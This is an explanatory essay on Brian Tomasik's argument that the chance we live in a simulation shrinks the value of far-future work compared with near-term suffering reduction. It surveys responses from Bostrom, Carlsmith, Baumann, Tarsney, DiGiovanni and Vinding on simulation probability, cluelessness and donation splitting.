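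Tomasik finds it hard to see why nearly every civilization would destroy itself when ours seems to have a decent chance of colonizing space. He thinks a physical barrier to large-scale colonization is more likely. In that case, humanity might still last another 100 million years on Earth, about a million times as long as the next century. Without intense digital experiences, T would be about 1, and with D at 10^-3 the far future would outweigh the near term by a factor of about 1,000. Even that factor may be too high, because Tomasik doubts that we can reliably influence events millions of years away without advanced AI to preserve our goals, except in a few areas such as carbon emissions.

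### Whether simulated lives count

Copies multiply the value of near-term help only if the simulated people and animals it reaches can feel something. Tomasik is confident that he would care about simulated humans, and points out that anyone who doesn't should care less about the far future too, since most of its inhabitants would probably be digital. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious would multiply both the value of help inside simulations and the value of a digital far future by 0.1, so L/S would hardly change. L/S would rise for someone with the same doubt who expects a vast far future of biological minds.

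Some people regard whether simulations count as a moral question about which minds matter, rather than a factual one. They can't simply average the answers "yes" and "no", because the result depends on whether they measure in units of biological or simulated welfare. Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem. Tomasik suggests treating moral views as factions in a parliament and giving the faction that cares about simulations some influence.

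The possibility that duplicates don't count separately is a greater threat to his argument. A LessWrong user wrote that they weren't sure they cared much about duplicates, though they later changed their mind. If a thousand identical copies of a suffering person matter no more than one, helping all of them is worth a thousandth of what Tomasik supposes. The value of helping the far future falls just as much if its minds are equally repetitive, but a civilization might deliberately make each mind different. In the extreme case, the 10^24 simulated Earths in Tomasik's model would count as one, and L/S would return to 10^31.

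Tomasik finds it intuitively wrong to count many copies as little more than one. He also cites Bostrom's argument that an infinite universe probably contains every possible human brain state whatever we do, so if duplicates added nothing, no act could make suffering worse or better. Tomasik expects most simulations to differ in small ways, down to which neurons fire. Someone who discounted near-copies as well would have to say that two similar deaths are less bad when the victims are identical twins with similar lives.

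Tomasik's argument requires the copies to share only your current sensory inputs and your choices, not your whole environment. If you give money to a hospital in a million simulations, the patients can be different people in each one. A reader of the LessWrong link post objected that quantum physics rules out perfect copies, but the argument doesn't need them. Another reader replied that a copy could still be so good that no experiment could reveal it as a copy.

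A more obscure proposal gives each mind less moral weight the longer the description needed to locate it in the universe. A simulated person needs a longer description than a biological one, since it has to specify the computer and the simulation as well as the person. Tomasik replies that most minds in the far future would be hard to locate too, and that it would take a detailed calculation to tell whether they or simulated people would lose more weight.

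Tomasik concedes more to the possibility that basic physical processes can suffer and that we could permanently change the laws of physics to reduce that suffering. The benefit might be greater than anything we could achieve for digital minds. Unlike a larger digital civilization, it would bring no extra simulations of Earth, so the number of simulated good deeds would not grow with it. Tomasik thinks this could rescue future fanaticism. But it does so by raising the stakes in an unlikely scenario until that scenario dominates, as in Pascal's mugging.

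### Do we live in a simulation?

Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at about 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers put it at roughly 25% in 2022, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*. Both estimates are far higher than Tomasik's argument requires.

Teruji Thomas argues for a much higher probability that we live in a simulation in *Simulation Expectation* (2021), a working paper that Riley Harris summarized for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Thomas considers everyone who lives in an "Earthy" world, meaning a minor variation on twenty-first-century Earth. If we are not in a simulation, our descendants might run an enormous number of Earthy simulations, so the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is very high. Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least as high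 as that ratio. For example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a billion people are simulated for every unsimulated one, the expected ratio is a million, and the odds that we are simulated are at least a million to one in favor.

The argument's weak point is that Thomas needs one in a thousand to be the probability given that we are not in a simulation. Under the self-sampling assumption, not being in a simulation would be powerful evidence that there are few of them. A prior probability of one in a thousand would fall to about 10^-12, the expected ratio would be only one in a thousand, and we would probably not be in a simulation. The definition of "Earthy" is also a problem. Our world seems to have existed for billions of years before there was any life, and few simulators would bother to run that period. If an Earthy world must really have such a past, there may be few Earthy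 simulations, but if it need not, the definition may leave out important evidence.

Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), treats simulation arguments, anthropic reasoning and infinite ethics as problems for longtermism. The usual case for longtermism places us near the start of a civilization that will eventually spread through the reachable universe, and simulation arguments cast doubt on that. Carlsmith borrows Ajeya Cotra's image of a "train to crazy town", which some effective altruists leave before it reaches longtermism because the reasoning has become too strange, and suggests that the train may continue past longtermism.

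In an earlier, informal version of the thesis's chapter on simulation arguments, Carlsmith distinguished two types. The first type starts from our ordinary picture of the world, adds a future full of ancestor simulations, and concludes that we can't tell where in the picture we are. Carlsmith thinks this fails. If you wake up as a human and read a truthful sign saying that there are nine simulated squid people and one unsimulated human, you know you are the unsimulated human. Similarly, future historians won't know exactly which books were on Carlsmith's shelves, so on the ordinary picture anyone who sees those exact books is the original Carlsmith.

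The second type of argument depends on how likely different worlds were before we observed anything. Some possible worlds contain an unsimulated Carlsmith with those books, and others with a similar structure contain a simulated one. Unless we have a reason to favour the unsimulated worlds in advance, we should take the simulated ones seriously. Carlsmith prefers this type, partly because it doesn't require assumptions about how much computing power advanced civilizations have, but he remains wary of it.

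The bookshelf is also a problem for Tomasik, because he requires your copies to share your current sensory inputs. If no simulated person sees what you see, you may have no exact copies in your descendants' simulations. Tomasik could look for them in a much larger universe, or count people who see different books but reason about charity as you do. The second option seems more promising, but he would then need to estimate how often those people choose as you do.

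In the *Analysis* article, a different Harris builds on work by Preston Greene to defend Bostrom's second horn, that advanced civilizations hardly ever run ancestor simulations. A civilization that might live in a simulation may depend on computers it cannot see. If it simulates conscious people, they may run simulations of their own, and so on, until the computers in basement reality are overloaded or somebody at a lower level shuts everything down to protect themselves. No civilization can tell how close it is to that limit, so any that wants to survive has a strong reason not to start. Harris thinks this would restrain even civilizations as careless as ours has been about nuclear weapons and the climate, because in this case each one is safer if it holds back, whatever the others do.

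The fear of being shut down is a reason to lower F, though not to zero. The danger comes mostly from simulations that last long enough for their inhabitants to build more. Tomasik counts simulations that end before space colonization, which can avoid much of this danger. The fear also tends to undermine itself, because if it stopped everyone from running simulations, a civilization would have little reason to think it lived in one, and so little reason to fear running its own. If the fear made full simulations a billion times rarer than Tomasik guessed, F would be 10^-15 and L/S would be 10^16.

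## What the argument implies for people who want to reduce suffering

Near-term work to reduce suffering includes making slaughter less painful and keeping insect numbers down. Far-future work aims to make later civilizations less likely to cause suffering on a vast scale. In a companion essay from 2015, Tomasik compares a charity of each kind. The Humane Slaughter Association reduces the pain of slaughter for millions of animals. The Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik helped to create and which later published his simulation essay, studies how altruists could make the future kinder.

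Tomasik leaves out most work to prevent human extinction because protecting humanity from engineered diseases or asteroids makes space colonization more likely, which he fears would multiply suffering. He makes an exception for work on the dangers of AI. A rogue AI would probably colonize space too, and he thinks efforts to reduce that danger are reasonably likely to reduce suffering overall.

Tomasik grants that readers who do want to prevent extinction can use a milder D. If they remove the entire hundredfold discount for influence that doesn't last, L/S rises from 10^7 to 10^9.

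### Why Tomasik splits his donations

The ratio of ten million compares only the intended effects of far-future and near-term work. Real charities differ by much less, because near-term work also changes the far future. For instance, a campaign for humane slaughter may lead more people to take animals seriously, which could eventually affect how they treat digital minds. Tomasik concludes that far-future charities are not millions of times better than near-term ones, and probably not even thousands.

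At the end of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Tomasik favours a mix of near-term work, far-future work and research into questions like this one. He adds that someone who cared only about expected value might put most of their effort into the far future. In the companion essay, he says he feels the need to give at least about 40% of his resources to near-term work. He argues that "splitting is rational if you have more than one utility function". Part of him wants to maximize expected value, and another part can't bear to leave people and animals in extreme pain that someone could clearly prevent.

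He also has practical reasons that don't depend on simulations. He has often thought he had found the last consideration that could change his priorities and then found another, so he is wary of relying entirely on the latest calculation. Competition from near-term projects may keep far-future research from becoming philosophy done merely for fun. He also worries that if he stopped responding to present suffering, he might drift toward a moral view that had little to do with compassion.

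The 40% figure doesn't follow from any of this or from the simulation argument. Tomasik presents the figure as a fact about what he cares about. He would rather admit to a second set of values than persuade himself that far-future work does less good.

### A gap of only ten to one

Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, wrote a short supplement to the companion essay. He estimates that 92% of expected suffering lies more than a thousand years ahead. Like Tomasik, he reasons as if he controlled all of his copies, so he counts near-term suffering once for each copy that could affect it. He also estimates that 90% of the difference a typical altruistic project makes comes from its effects on the far future. On his view, the far future matters at most about ten times as much as the near term.

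The two percentages are close because Baumann doesn't think near-term work has a large practical advantage. He accepts that our influence on the far future may fade by many orders of magnitude. But near-term work is also harder than it looks, because most attempts to help wild animals have chaotic effects. Reducing their habitat has more predictable effects, but he rules it out because it conflicts with what many other people value. The far future isn't clearly more neglected either, because very few people work on the suffering of wild animals, let alone insects, while future generations will be able to work on the far future themselves.

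Tomasik's D compares far-future work with near-term work, so his tenfold discount for uncertainty disappears if near-term work is just as uncertain. L/S would then rise to about 10^8.

Yet Baumann ends up with a much smaller gap than Tomasik, because he puts much less of the suffering in the far future. The amount of suffering doesn't depend on D, so with Tomasik's inputs the far future contains T / F, or 10^10, times as much suffering as the near term does across all copies. Baumann's 92% gives a ratio of about 11.5. If T were 1, F would have to be about 9% to give that ratio, which would mean that simulated planets like ours contained almost a tenth of all future experience. With Tomasik's T of 10^4, no possible value of F gives a ratio that low.

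Baumann estimates his percentages without a model, by starting from Hanson's leverage penalty, which cancels out the size of the future, and then asking how strongly the evidence points the other way. He counts our apparent ability to affect a vast future as strong evidence that we can affect it. But we might be in a simulation that ends when someone builds advanced AI. Something might destroy almost every civilization at about our stage, or the universe might contain so many civilizations that ours matters less than it seems. He says he doesn't have a good answer for how to weigh these possibilities, but he leans towards taking the world at face value. Given that leaning, 92% is surprisingly low, because a future as large as it appears would contain nearly all expected suffering.

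### Helping animals inside a simulation

Near-term help counts only in simulations that contain someone to help. Tomasik coined the word "solipsish" for simulations of a few people in a small area for a short time, like the party in Hanson's example. Simulators could run about seven billion simulations of you alone with the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth. This doesn't justify selfishness, because few simulators would want huge numbers of copies of you in particular. Tomasik considers whether famous people, such as Elon Musk, might have more copies than the rest of us because they are more interesting to simulate. He still wouldn't advise them to be selfish, because they can do more for others while sacrificing less.

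Small simulations that leave out animals are a more realistic concern. Tomasik wonders whether there might be 5 or 20 times as many of these as simulations that include animals. If there are 20 times as many, helping a friend could do good in 21 times as many simulations as helping a wild animal. He thinks this may be the first good reason to give slightly more weight to those near us. But it doesn't make the far future more important than animals, because your copies in the small simulations can't help the far future either. It also adds little to the case for helping the global poor, since some of these simulations leave them out too.

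Tomasik also doubts that simulators could convincingly leave out most of the world. A person's friends have to behave believably, and so do the friends of those friends, so it might be easier to simulate everyone. Farm animals and large wild animals would also have to look right whenever someone was watching. Simulators might be able to use cruder models for plankton or for what happens underground. If so, helping the smallest wild animals could be less valuable than it looks.

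Reducing the number of wild animals could also backfire. Simulating an animal's brain takes computing power, and simulators might use whatever they save to run more Earths. In an extreme example of Tomasik's, wild animals experience 10,000 sent-years for every human sent-year, and we eliminate 90% of the animals. If the simulators use all the saved computing power for more simulations of the same kind, they can run almost ten times as many. For each original simulation, the wild animals' total falls only from 10,000 sent-years to 9,991.

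The effect is much smaller if most of the computing goes to lifeless processes. If weather, groundwater and the like take up 99% of it, halving the amount of life reduces the computing each simulation needs by only 0.5%. Even if the simulators responded by running 0.5% more Earths, wild-animal suffering would fall by almost half. Scientists who already had enough simulations might not run any more. But they might use the computing for something else, which a negative utilitarian would have to hope involved less suffering. Tomasik suggests monitoring what happens deep underground in more detail, so that simulators have to use more of their computing on rock.

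Humane slaughter largely avoids this problem. The animals still live and die, so the simulation takes about as much computing power as before, but their deaths are less painful in every copy.

Monitoring wildlife raises a different worry, because it might force simulators to add detail that they had left out. Tomasik gives an example for one hectare of land, where B is the amount of suffering if the animals are fully simulated:

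- There is a 50% chance that the simulation already includes the animals in full detail. Monitoring then helps people reduce their suffering by 10%, for an expected gain of 0.05 × B.
- There is a 45% chance that the animals are too crude to matter morally and would stay that way, so monitoring makes no difference.
- There is a 5% chance that monitoring turns crude animals into ones that can suffer. Suffering rises from about zero to 90% of B, for an expected loss of 0.045 × B.

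The loss cancels nine-tenths of the gain. Tomasik says he has no idea whether these percentages are reasonable. He mentions cameras in factory farms as another case, so the worry might still partly apply to a campaign for humane slaughter that relied on cameras.

### Can we reliably help the far future?

Changing the value of D could affect what someone should do more than any of these complications. If D is below 10^-10 instead of Tomasik's 10^-3, near-term work is the better choice. D might be much lower than Tomasik's figure because our influence may not last, a possibility the philosopher Christian Tarsney models in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

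Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 10^14, a figure he considers far too pessimistic. The benefit of survival lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant, which might be a new catastrophe that wipes out humanity or the rise of another civilization that would have taken our place if we had died out. If such events occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(-*rt*).

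If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the extinction work does more good as long as these events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays in the solar system, it does more good only if they happen less often than about once every 83 million years.

Such events weaken the case for far-future work much more in Tomasik's model than in Tarsney's. Tarsney calculates that, with one event every 100,000 years, the extinction work does about 33,000 times as much good as the health programmes. For Tomasik's model, we can suppose that the future lasts a billion years and that the amount of experience at any time grows with the cube of the time elapsed, as it roughly would if civilization spread steadily in all directions. The expected share of experience that comes before the first event is then about 24 / (*r* × 10^9)^4, or 2 × 10^-15. Using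 this share in place of Tomasik's hundredfold discount makes D about 2 × 10^-16, so near-term work does roughly 400,000 times as much good as far-future work. A larger future wouldn't make up for the lost influence, because its size cancels out.

This result depends on being almost certain that our influence will fade. If there is a 1% chance that a change lasts for good, perhaps because an advanced AI keeps the goals that people gave it, then applying Tomasik's other discount, a factor of ten, gives a D of at least 10^-3, his original estimate. Near-term work is better only if the chance of lasting influence is below about one in a billion. Tarsney likewise finds that uncertainty about *r* strengthens the expected-value case for the far future, though on some plausible views that case then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

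The tenfold discount reflects Tomasik's uncertainty about whether far-future work does good or harm. In the companion essay he wrote that the case for far-future work could hold even if our guesses were right only 50.0000000001% of the time, because so much is at stake. That argument fails if simulations cancel out the size of the future. With his other inputs unchanged, an accuracy that close to chance gives an L/S of about 0.0004.

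Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that we can justify any precise figure. He argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that we can't conceive of many of the relevant futures, so we can't compare the overall expected value of different strategies. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he adds that settling on a best guess would be arbitrary. Suppose your evidence supports any confidence between 48% and 58% that a project will help the far future. Its net chance of doing good is then anywhere from -4% to +16%. D could be positive or negative, so you can't use Tomasik's formula to decide which kind of work to choose.

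Near-term work isn't automatically better, because it also has unpredictable effects on the far future. For a future 10^30 times as large as the present, Tomasik's inputs give 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one. But on the real Earth, a side effect that changed the value of the far future by one part in 10^10 would matter as much as the near-term help on all the simulated Earths combined. DiGiovanni says that people who think it is permissible to set aside consequences they are clueless about should arguably prioritize near-term causes. But that permission is a further ethical assumption, and he doesn't think the impartial case for altruism justifies it.

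Magnus Vinding, Baumann's co-founder, is sceptical that we are completely clueless, but argues that we could still reduce suffering if we were. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* gives the example of saving either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive. It is more compassionate to save the 1,000, even if we have no idea what will follow in the long run. In an earlier essay, Vinding imagines someone who gives 95% of their credence to a view that counts all consequences and 5% to one that counts only those we can realistically assess. If the first view offers no guidance, they can act on the second. He cites Tomasik's 40% as a similar compromise.

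Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) challenges the idea that one option is better only if it comes out ahead on every reasonable estimate. One simple alternative is to compare the midpoints of the ranges. In the example above, the midpoint is +6%, so D would be positive. Tomasik gives the same figure for many far-future questions. DiGiovanni, who was a judge in the essay competition that Vinding had entered, replied that we can't tell which end of the range is further from zero. Aldred and Tremlett, in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), report that Vinding shared second place among 76 entries, but that the entries hadn't significantly changed the judges' minds.

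### Other advice for people who may be simulated

Preston Greene, whose work Harris used to defend Bostrom's second horn, warns against trying to find out whether we live in a simulation. He compares it to a drug trial that researchers stop because the patients have discovered who is getting the placebo, which makes the trial useless. Simulators might likewise switch us off if physicists proved that our world was artificial, and Greene thinks that building ancestor simulations carries a similar risk. Most people would consider a shutdown a catastrophe, but a negative utilitarian would also consider how much suffering the simulators' next simulation would contain.

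We may also become simulators ourselves. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, Saad (2023) expects future simulation technology both to create catastrophic risks and to offer ways of reducing them. Tomasik's example of far-future work, opposing detailed simulations of ecosystems, targets one such risk.
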